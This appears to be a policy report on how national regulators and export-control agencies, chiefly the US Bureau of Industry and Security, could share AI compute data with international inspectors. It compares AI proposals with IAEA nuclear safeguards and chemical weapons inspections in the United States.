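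He would then have an International AI Agency "harmonize" and monitor the national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that states follow the rules. It would begin by testing models and, in its last phase, carry out trial audits and inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would create a registry of advanced chips with unique identifiers, followed by random audits of who holds them. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic regimes.

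The import rule would give many governments a strong reason to set up a competent regulator, especially in countries that buy all their chips abroad, such as most of those now hoping to attract data centres. An agreement most needs the United States and China, but the rule would have less influence on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and whose government would be among the main enforcers. Its influence on China would shrink each year that China's own chip industry improves.

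Belfield assumes that a country would have a contact for the international agency but does not describe the role. In his account of the domestic regime, the regulator deals with companies and reassures its own government. He does not say who would send the regulator's figures to the international agency or accompany foreign inspectors, or whether the anonymised usage reports could leave the country.

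### AI safety institutes as regulators

Several proposals would build on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that some countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. Using them would avoid the delay of creating a new organisation.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the institutes into independent national regulators. The policy brief is from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations and an application licence to build on a licensed model. Cloud providers and data centres able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges against offenders,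 and a safety board could order a shutdown.

The compute licence would supply nearly all the chip data that the second premise requires, and much more. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, the threshold is only 100 chips, which draw up to 70 kilowatts and would fit in a modest server room. Even at full speed, they would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations (10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds). The 2024 BIS threshold was a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to split a large cluster into small undeclared ones, but it would also require universities and ordinary firms to register, which an agreement on large-scale AI hardly needs.

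ControlAI's brief does not mention foreign inspectors. The regulator it proposes would have the domestic powers of a national counterpart, but no stated duty or permission to share anything abroad.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would set a compute threshold above which AI development would require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developers' information security and how the companies govern themselves. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, expressly includes loss of control over AI among those risks.

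Each institute would thus belong to the network that decides whether to pause development, including in its own country. Information could flow easily between the institutes because they would be colleagues. But the arrangement also blurs the line between the inspected state and the inspectorate, which nuclear safeguards keep fairly clear. If the American institute told the network that an American data centre was complying, it would be both supplying evidence and helping to judge it. The treaty's outline assigns powers to the network as a whole and leaves open which body in each country would gather the chip data or get auditors into a building. It too assumes that some national body will act as the contact.

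Most national AI institutes would have to change a lot to take on compute verification. Their staff test models, which takes different skills from counting chips. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not regulate. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggested a more modest start. It recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

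Martin and Kelly (2026) proposed another plan for the two countries in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online journal Just Security the day before the Shenzhen summit. They argue that governments can constrain the development and release of the most advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Someone in each country would have to receive those reports and give the auditors access, but Martin and Kelly's summary of the model does not name a domestic body for either task.

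### A FINRA for AI

The United States came closest to creating an AI regulator in 2026, with a plan that had little to do with chips. The plan was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory, the industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

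Thomas proposed an AI version in April. Google adopted the structure in June, while OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favoured building up CAISI as the main federal institution for the safety of advanced AI. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States.

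Within days, the Trump administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC.

Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation over the summer, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Some campaigners disliked the idea of self-regulation. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits of AI models. Bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had also stalled by the end of the month,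 according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The White House instead produced a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the president appears to have created a FINRA-style regulator for AI.

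A regulator built to Thomas's detailed design would probably not have been a compute authority. The design uses compute in two ways. Any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join, and compute providers would fund the regulator through a fee set as a percentage of spending on compute. The regulator's staff would audit how companies train and test models, but Thomas does not ask them to count chips or inspect data centres for undeclared activity. The fee might still be useful, because collecting it would require knowing which companies provide compute and how much money is involved. That information would be a start on a register, although it would measure compute in dollars rather than chips.

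These designs also have no place for foreign inspectors. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances they would need for sensitive tests, and he would make foreign AI companies follow the rules without giving them a vote on those rules. In the long run he prefers Google's reciprocity proposal, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. That could work between allies, but it would not reassure a government that suspects another of hiding a training run. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on the new body for allied governments, which is more open than Thomas's version but would not help with China.

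A later Congress could still adapt the structure. The private body could do the technical work while its government supervisor signed the declarations and dealt with inspectors, much as Japan's nuclear regulator relies on the Nuclear Material Control Center. Thomas would build the supervisor out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would answer to the same secretary as BIS, the export-control agency. He would leave CAISI's international coordination in NIST, so the officials who talk to foreign governments would not work for the supervisor.

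## The objection that export-control agencies cannot share compute data

The case for a new regulator depends heavily on the idea that BIS, the US export-control agency, cannot share what it knows about AI chips. "Cannot" could mean that the law forbids BIS to show its records to foreign inspectors, that BIS would refuse even where the law allows it, or that foreign governments would not believe an agency whose job is to deny them chips. Congress can solve the first problem by changing the law, and the president can solve the second by overruling the agency, but neither can make China trust BIS.

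### What the confidentiality law covers

BIS gets most of its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's confidentiality clause (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)) covers licence applications, BIS's decisions on them, evidence from investigations, and anything companies submit under a record-keeping or reporting requirement. BIS must withhold all of this from "public disclosure", so a journalist could not get it through a freedom-of-information request. But the clause lets the Secretary of Commerce release it after determining that release is in the national interest, and does not require the company's consent or a vote in Congress.

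Giving a file to inspectors who must keep it confidential is arguably not public disclosure. A cautious government lawyer might reply that the clause also lists who may receive the information, and that everyone on the list is American. BIS cannot use the clause to withhold information from Congress or its auditors, export-enforcement agencies share it with one another, and other federal agencies may get it case by case. If Congress had wanted foreign inspectors to see the files, it could have listed them too. But the clause also protects information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation", so Congress seems to have expected some export-control data to be exchanged under treaties. The Secretary's power to release information would probably settle the argument, whichever reading is right.

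Exporters also file electronic forms about their shipments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the government may use these only for official purposes that the Secretary of Commerce authorises, so the Secretary also decides whether this data can be shared.

The claim that the law forbids sharing is therefore mostly wrong for licence files and shipping records. A bigger legal problem is that nothing obliges the Secretary to share. An inspectorate would need figures regularly, but a Secretary who approved a release in March could refuse one in June. Classified intelligence is harder to share because it follows separate rules, and a finding under this clause would not declassify it.

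### When showing something counts as exporting it

The US Export Control Reform Act's definition of an export includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A conversation can count, and so can letting someone look at equipment, if it reveals controlled technology. BIS normally treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer in Texas would therefore need the same kind of licence to show a Chinese inspector the design files for an advanced chip as to email them to Beijing.

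This would not rule out most inspections, because "technology" here means the know-how needed to develop, make or operate a controlled item. An inspector could not learn how to make a chip from a building's address, its electricity bill or the number of chips inside. But an inspector who read the code that schedules training jobs, or opened a server with an unusual design, might well receive controlled technology.

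Inspectors could do some checks without receiving any code. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that no export takes place when foreigners use commercial software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A November 2026 rule narrowed this position, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power. An inspector who typed a query and got back a total would not be renting anything, so the older reasoning might still apply.

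The list of controlled technology also changes. In January 2025 BIS created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's models. Dodge and Hochberg complain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the department's letter to the company left unclear whether the controls covered the models themselves, their use, or both. Inspectors who wanted to examine a model would need to know which.

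The deemed-export rule gives little reason to prefer a new compute authority over BIS. It applies to whoever reveals the technology, so a company showing inspectors around would need a licence from BIS whichever agency had arranged the visit. BIS could therefore obstruct some inspections even if it had no other part in the agreement, unless Congress or BIS exempted inspectors.

### BIS's 2024 plan for domestic reports

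BIS's September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required reports on large American clusters. Those reports would have come under a stricter secrecy law than BIS's licence files do.

Any company with a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or a training run above 10^26 operations, would have had to email BIS every quarter about the past quarter and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, with shorter deadlines for filling gaps and clarifying answers.

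The six-month forecast was sensible because a company could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two quarterly reports. A cluster exactly at the threshold needs a million seconds (10^26 ÷ 10^20), or just under 12 days, to perform that many operations at peak speed, and 29 days at 40 per cent of peak. If companies had reported only past activity, BIS would often have learned of such a run too late.

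BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year, a small burden for firms of that size. A national authority could probably collect this kind of data without a large staff, although checking it would take more work.

BIS relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries that national defence depends on. BIS described the reports as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store them. Section 705 of the act prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it "is contrary to the national defense".

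This test is harder to meet than the one for export licences, so the size of a cluster in Texas would have been harder to share than the licence for chips sold to Malaysia. The president, rather than the Secretary of Commerce, makes the decision, and the ban is not limited to public disclosure. To show inspectors the list of American clusters, a president would have had to find that withholding it harmed the national defence. A president could make that finding, since an agreement that restrained a rival might well help national defence, but few officials would want to rely on it for monthly reporting.

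BIS appears never to have issued a final rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. But it had already sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, so it obtained some answers.

The proposal's contact worked in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which deals with the state of American industry. An export-control agency can therefore contain an office that does other work. But BIS justified the reports by the military's need for AI and chose a secrecy law that fit that purpose. A law that justified similar reports by an international agreement could have set different terms from the start.

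### What BIS can track in late 2026

BIS has strong powers to follow chips abroad. The section of the U.S. Code that contains the confidentiality clause also lets BIS agents demand records, issue subpoenas, check buyers before approving a licence and visit them after shipment. They can also go undercover, seize goods and make arrests. But Congress granted these powers to enforce export controls, so BIS could not simply use them to audit a training run in Texas on behalf of an international inspectorate.

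In 2024 BIS also created a programme for pre-approved foreign data centres, which may have to let American officials in to check that they are meeting its conditions (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). An international inspectorate would ask American data centres for similar access.

The November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November, will bring in more information about rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, less than a hundredth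 of the 2024 threshold for American clusters. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings.

Exporters also need a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there without a licence, but the exporter must report the transactions. BIS should therefore get a fairly good picture of the advanced chips going into new data centres in those five countries.

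All of this depends on paperwork and occasional visits, and chips can move after the paperwork is complete. Congress may add location tracking through the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

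The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's attestation or a signal from the chip that reveals its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which belongs to the association, did not respond to requests for comment.

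Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House committee's version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the worry is reasonable, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. As of mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text due in December.

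Even if the bill passes, it would not fill the gap in BIS's records of American data centres, because the tracking requirement in that version applies only to chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. The tracking data could be more useful for checking whether another country's declaration is complete, but they are also the data BIS would have the strongest reasons to protect.

### Why BIS might refuse even if it could share

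Some of the reluctance would be about sharing data on American companies. A list of the largest clusters, with addresses and customers, would help a foreign government choose targets for espionage or, in a war, for attack.

Licence files also reveal business secrets. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps a company's shipments of certain AI chips to China at half the number it ships to customers for use in the United States. If a file showed 200,000 chips bound for China, a reader could work out that the company had shipped at least 400,000 of the same chip for US use. The rule's conditions also cover manufacturing capacity and how the Chinese buyer screens remote users.

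Smuggling leads are riskier to share. Suppose BIS hears from an informant that a warehouse outside Shanghai holds 5,000 undeclared chips. The inspectorate would want this lead more than almost anything else in BIS's files, because it could show that China's declaration was incomplete. But an inspectorate that China had joined would probably employ Chinese nationals. If one of them passed the lead to Beijing, the chips would be gone before inspectors arrived and the informant might be in prison. BIS may soon have more such informants to protect, since the Senate voted in May for a whistleblower programme on chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

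A right to reject individual inspectors, like the one states have under nuclear safeguards, would only partly help. It could keep a particular person out of an American data centre, but the data would still go to the inspectorate's headquarters. The Export Control Reform Act limits the sharing of enforcement information even among American agencies, to protect intelligence and police sources. Officials who work under that rule would be unlikely to share it more freely with an international body.

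The agency's purpose adds to the problem. The November rule, as Johnson quotes it, aims to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

Some officials would also think that the United States gained nothing by sharing. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, while US courts would make American companies comply. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, partly because one model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any visible change in the equipment. That is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but it has less force against a limit on the size of training runs, since inspectors can count chips and measure how long they run. The risk that China would hide entire sites is harder to dismiss. If Dodge and Hochberg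 are right about verification in general, though, a new compute authority would do no better than BIS, and the United States should not sign the agreement at all.

BIS might not make the final decision on sharing data. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. A White House with that much control could also order BIS to share data with inspectors. BIS officials would still decide day to day how much of a document to black out and how quickly to answer a query, so they could delay an inspectorate for months without formally refusing a request.

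### Whether other governments would believe BIS

Chinese officials have good reason to dislike BIS. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the agency told exporters that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate. Chinese officials would not welcome a declaration of American compute signed by the same agency.

But as the US counterpart, BIS would report on American data centres, not Chinese ones. It has no special motive to lie about American data centres, and the inspectorate would take its own measurements whichever agency signed the declaration.

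There seems to be no direct evidence on whether foreign governments would trust an export-control agency less in this role. The nearest evidence is a prediction by Nguyen and colleagues, in their July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards. If close allies would hesitate, China presumably would too. However, that body would judge other countries' AI models, while a national counterpart only has to report on its own country.

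Distrust could do more harm when information flows towards BIS. China's inventory probably includes smuggled chips, which an honest declaration would have to count. Chinese officials might fear that the figures would reach BIS, which could trace the chips to their sellers and punish those sellers. The inspectorate could promise to keep each country's declaration from the others, as the IAEA does. But BIS staff who dealt with its inspectors every week might pick up hints about what they had found elsewhere, and China would be aware of that risk.

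A separate American authority would reduce this risk only if the law let it withhold information from BIS. The Export Control Reform Act requires officials with export-control responsibilities to pass on information relevant to enforcement. If that duty covered the new authority, it would have to give BIS any such information it learned from inspectors. Congress would have to exempt the authority and perhaps punish leaks to BIS as well as to the press.

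### Whether a new regulator would inherit the secrecy

Defenders of BIS can reply that secrecy rules apply to the information, whichever office holds it. If a new compute authority received BIS's licence files, the confidentiality clause would presumably still protect them, and intelligence reports would remain classified. The new authority might even have less access than BIS, because federal agencies that do not enforce export controls receive such files only case by case. On this view, the government would pay for a new agency that faced the same limits on sharing data.

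A new regulator could also create secrets. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a body that tests advanced AI models with FINRA, the brokerage regulator. They write that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national-security asset, but that an AI evaluator would soon produce one, for instance by discovering how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks. Its early access to models from every leading company would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

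They warn that if the evaluator handled classified findings badly, it could become a branch of the intelligence community without the usual protections. If it avoided such findings altogether, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. They suggest that a small group of cleared staff inside the intelligence community should help improve the tests without letting the government write them.

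This is strong evidence against the idea that civilian status makes information easy to share. It applies less to a regulator that only keeps a register of chips, because a count of 40,000 chips does not reveal how to break into a power grid. A compute authority that also tested models, as ControlAI wants, would face the whole problem. Counting chips and testing models may therefore belong in separate offices, even though a single regulator would be more convenient for companies.

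A register of chips could also be sensitive. Under US classification rules, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately. Each cluster's address might be in local planning records, but a complete national list that included each site's running time could show how much computing power the country had to spare. A security agency could reasonably argue for classifying such a list.

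### A law written for sharing

Supporters of a new authority can answer that it could collect its own unclassified reports from companies instead of receiving BIS's files, under a law that requires it to pass those reports to the inspectorate. Operators would report the number and type of chips at each site and how long they ran. The authority would never hold the smuggling leads or the intelligence, so it could not leak them and would not have to check every document for them before answering a query.

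Congress has already written a law of this kind for the Chemical Weapons Convention. *22 USC 6744* exempts chemical companies' confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, but requires the government to provide information to the treaty's inspectorate in accordance with the treaty, and to other member states where the treaty requires it. By contrast, the Secretary of Commerce can choose whether to release export licences.

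The law protects companies too. An official who knowingly gives protected information to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to five years. The same rule covers the inspectorate's employees, although diplomatic immunity might make them hard to prosecute. Before releasing a company's protected data for other reasons, the government normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections.

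An AI version would also need to specify who may classify the national list of clusters and on what grounds. Otherwise, the duty to share could lose most of its value the first time a security agency objected. The law could, for example, forbid officials to classify any figure that the agreement requires the country to declare. A president who thought this too risky would at least discover the problem before signing the agreement.

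Keeping the authority away from intelligence means it would know less. Suppose BIS learns from a secret source that an unregistered site in Nevada holds 15,000 chips. If BIS tells nobody, the authority will sign an incomplete declaration in good faith, and foreign inspectors who later find the site may conclude that the United States lied. BIS could instead give the authority only the address. The authority's staff would visit under their own legal powers, count the chips and order the operator to register. The inspectorate would then receive an ordinary site report, and the source would stay secret. This works only if BIS is willing to pass on the address, so the authority would still need its help from time to time.

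Congress could also give BIS the same duty to share and require it to keep the new reports apart from its licence files. BIS already handles confidential data from chemical companies under rules that carry out the 1998 chemical weapons law. The legal argument therefore supports a new law more clearly than a new agency. A separate authority would mainly keep the people who answer inspectors away from smuggling leads, and from colleagues whose job is to stop China from getting chips. Whether that justifies a new agency depends partly on how well BIS and other American agencies have kept those jobs apart when foreign inspectors visited.

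## How US agencies already handle foreign nuclear and chemical inspectors

The United States already lets foreign inspectors into some of its nuclear and chemical plants, through two very different agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian regulator much like the proposed compute authority, handles the IAEA at commercial nuclear plants. BIS, the export-control agency that supposedly cannot share its data, leads the American team when chemical weapons inspectors visit private industry. If the type of agency matters as much as supporters of a new authority believe, the NRC should be clearly more open than BIS.

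### How a nuclear plant becomes eligible for inspection

The United States accepted nuclear safeguards by choice. Hanks (2014), in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States*, traces this decision to industrial countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised not to ask any country to accept safeguards that the United States would refuse for itself, apart from activities with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. It lets the IAEA inspect plants from a list that the US government draws up but does not require it to inspect any.

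The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* explains how a plant gets onto this Eligible Facilities List. The NRC nominates a plant when a company applies for a licence to build it. Federal agencies then assess whether the plant has activities of "direct national security significance". If they find none, the plant joins the list and the State Department sends the new version to Congress, which has 60 days to review it. If Congress does not object, the State Department sends the list to the IAEA. The Energy Department nominates its own sites.

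The NRC does not make the decision that matters most for secrecy. It can presumably argue for a plant in the interagency committees on safeguards, such as the IAEA Steering Committee and the Subgroup on IAEA Safeguards, but it has to persuade other departments. The definitions in its regulations do not include "direct national security significance", which leaves those departments a lot of discretion over what the phrase means. The agreement also lets the government take a plant off the list later.

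Most commercial plants have passed this test. In December 2020 the list had close to 300 facilities, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, an FAQ page from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The IAEA had chosen only about 20 for inspection since 1980. Hanks counts 13 NRC-licensed plants among them: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. The NRC's page gives 12. Inspections at all 13 had ended by about 2005, and the IAEA has picked no NRC-licensed plant since 2010.

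The IAEA has carried out few inspections in the US, largely because of its budget. It has little reason to spend money looking for diversion in a country that already has nuclear weapons, so it has preferred plants that trade internationally or where it can learn methods to use elsewhere. The low number of inspections is therefore not evidence that the NRC kept inspectors out.

The only American site under full IAEA inspection is a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, which holds material the government no longer needs for defence. The vault belongs to the Energy Department, which also builds the country's nuclear weapons. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree (2024 or later), still lists one government site under full safeguards and four commercial sites under limited ones. A department that builds nuclear weapons can apparently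 host international inspectors when the government directs it to.

### Reports and escorts at nuclear plants

The four commercial sites are three fuel factories and a uranium enrichment plant. They report to the IAEA under a lighter arrangement that allows no regular inspections, only visits to confirm a plant's design.

Once the IAEA selects a plant, the government has 45 days to supply design information and must also send the usual initial inventory. The operator sends its figures to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a national database. NMMSS staff convert the figures to the IAEA's format, and the NRC reviews and submits the reports.

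The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, runs the NMMSS database, and the NRC helps pay for it. According to Rubenstone and colleagues, NMMSS covers privately owned material as well as material for national security. It handles more than half a million records a year and generates nearly ten thousand reports, a small share of which go to the IAEA. The government has therefore kept secret and reportable data in one system for decades and still sent inspectors the data it was required to report. A compute authority could probably do the same if someone labelled each record correctly when it came in.

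The NRC's main rules on inspectors are in *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, Part 75 of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC normally gives the IAEA everything operators submit under these rules. An operator can ask the NRC not to send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA, and the NRC then weighs the operator's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate. If the NRC agrees, it keeps the document where inspectors can still read it.

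The rules also let the NRC send a document to the IAEA even if it has decided that the document is too sensitive to publish.

A company with a secret process can also propose a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without watching the process itself.

But where the safeguards agreements allow it, the NRC may withhold a piece of design or site information from the IAEA entirely, either on its own initiative or at a company's request.

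When the IAEA wants to visit, it notifies the State Department, which tells the NRC, which tells the operator. The operator may admit only people whose credentials the NRC has confirmed. An NRC employee must stay with the inspectors throughout. Hanks points out that this is hard during a plant's annual stocktaking, when five or six inspectors may be working in different places, and suggests that the NRC and the IAEA share staff and equipment.

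The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has divided loyalties. *NRC's Role in Implementing International Safeguards* gives it the job of representing its licensees' concerns, at home and abroad, about trade secrets, security and disruption to their plants. This is reasonable, since operators would otherwise have nobody to speak for them, but it means that inspectors who work with a civilian regulator are also dealing with the industry's advocate.

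### The Additional Protocol

Since 2009 the United States has also had an additional protocol with the IAEA. Many of the companies it covers have no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC (2008), a presidential order divided the work among several agencies. The NRC handles its own licensees, the Defense and Energy departments handle the sites assigned to them, and the Commerce Department handles the remaining commercial activities. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the programme.

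A uranium mill with an NRC licence reports to the NRC, while an unlicensed factory that makes centrifuge parts reports to BIS. The two agencies use a common set of forms, and the answers go into the same US declaration. A civilian regulator and an export-control agency have done the same job for the same inspectorate for about seventeen years.

The protocol's national-security exclusion goes further than the Eligible Facilities List because it lets the government exclude individual activities and information as well as whole locations. Inspectors can take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, only where the government has specifically authorised it. When inspectors enter a site, their hosts may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. In exceptional cases, hosts may let only individual inspectors into part of a site.

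### BIS and the chemical weapons inspectors

BIS has much more experience with chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories because chemicals used to make ink, pesticides or flame retardants can also be used to make weapons.

The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and other chemicals with almost no commercial use, and a site that makes more than 100 grams of them in a year is open to inspection. The threshold is 10 tonnes for most Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses, and 200 tonnes for the mass-produced chemicals in Schedule 3. Large producers of many other organic chemicals also have to file declarations, since they might be able to switch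 to making more dangerous ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 put the convention into American law. A 1999 order by President Bill Clinton, reprinted in the U.S. Code, made the State Department the US National Authority, the contact point that the convention requires. The State Department coordinates the work with the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments. Commerce, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes the rules for industry, subject to the State Department's approval, and obtains warrants when companies refuse entry. According to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, BIS's rules do not apply to Defense or Energy facilities, and other federal agencies can exclude their own sites by notifying the State Department.

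The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) about 7,400 declarations and amendments by February 2006, according to the bureau's five-year review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). It had also hosted 67 inspections since May 2000, or about one a month. More than 640 American plant sites had to file declarations, and 97 per cent of them were open to inspection. These figures are twenty years old, but newer ones should exist because the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act requires the president to tell Congress every year how many inspections took place.

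According to the review, BIS demonstrated full compliance at every site inspected. This is the host country's assessment of itself, but the review also describes some problems. During the first eighteen months, American officials and OPCW teams repeatedly disagreed about how much access the convention required. They settled the disputes with better site tours and clearer guidance on where one plant ends and the next begins. The same disagreement would surely arise at a data centre campus where several companies rent space.

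BIS also found that head offices sometimes filled in declarations from sales records, although the rules required figures for what the factory had produced or consumed. The companies had to correct these declarations. An AI company could easily make a similar mistake by declaring all the chips it had bought, including those not yet installed.

The OPCW gets site-by-site information only on the facilities that have to declare. Trading companies and smaller users report just their imports and exports to BIS, which adds them into national totals. An AI agreement could treat companies below its threshold the same way.

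### A chemical inspection from notice to report

Suppose a factory in Ohio uses 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical a year to make ink. The company has declared this, and the OPCW decides to check.

The OPCW must notify the State Department at least 48 hours before its team reaches a Schedule 2 site. According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the State Department then has six hours to send the owner a written notice, if it can. BIS sends its own notice and asks whether the factory consents to the inspection. Once both notices arrive, the factory has four hours to agree.

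The U.S. Code lets the owner refuse for "any reason or no reason". BIS then asks a judge for an administrative warrant, and in this example it has 38 hours before the earliest time the inspectors could arrive. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the factory is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it under the convention's procedures and that the factory has had no more than one routine inspection that year. The factory normally gets no hearing. A company can therefore make the government get a warrant, but it cannot keep inspectors out of a declared site for long.

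Before the inspectors arrive, BIS can send a team, free of charge, to help the factory prepare. A Commerce Department official leads the host team that meets them. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany the inspectors and bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator from doing so. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that nobody would use the visit to look for unrelated violations. An AI law could bar export-enforcement agents for the same reason, although that would be awkward if BIS, which employs such agents, were the host.

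The factory briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then have 96 hours to tour the site, look at storage areas and production lines, interview staff and compare the declaration with production logs and inventories. They can see supporting records going back to the start of the previous calendar year.

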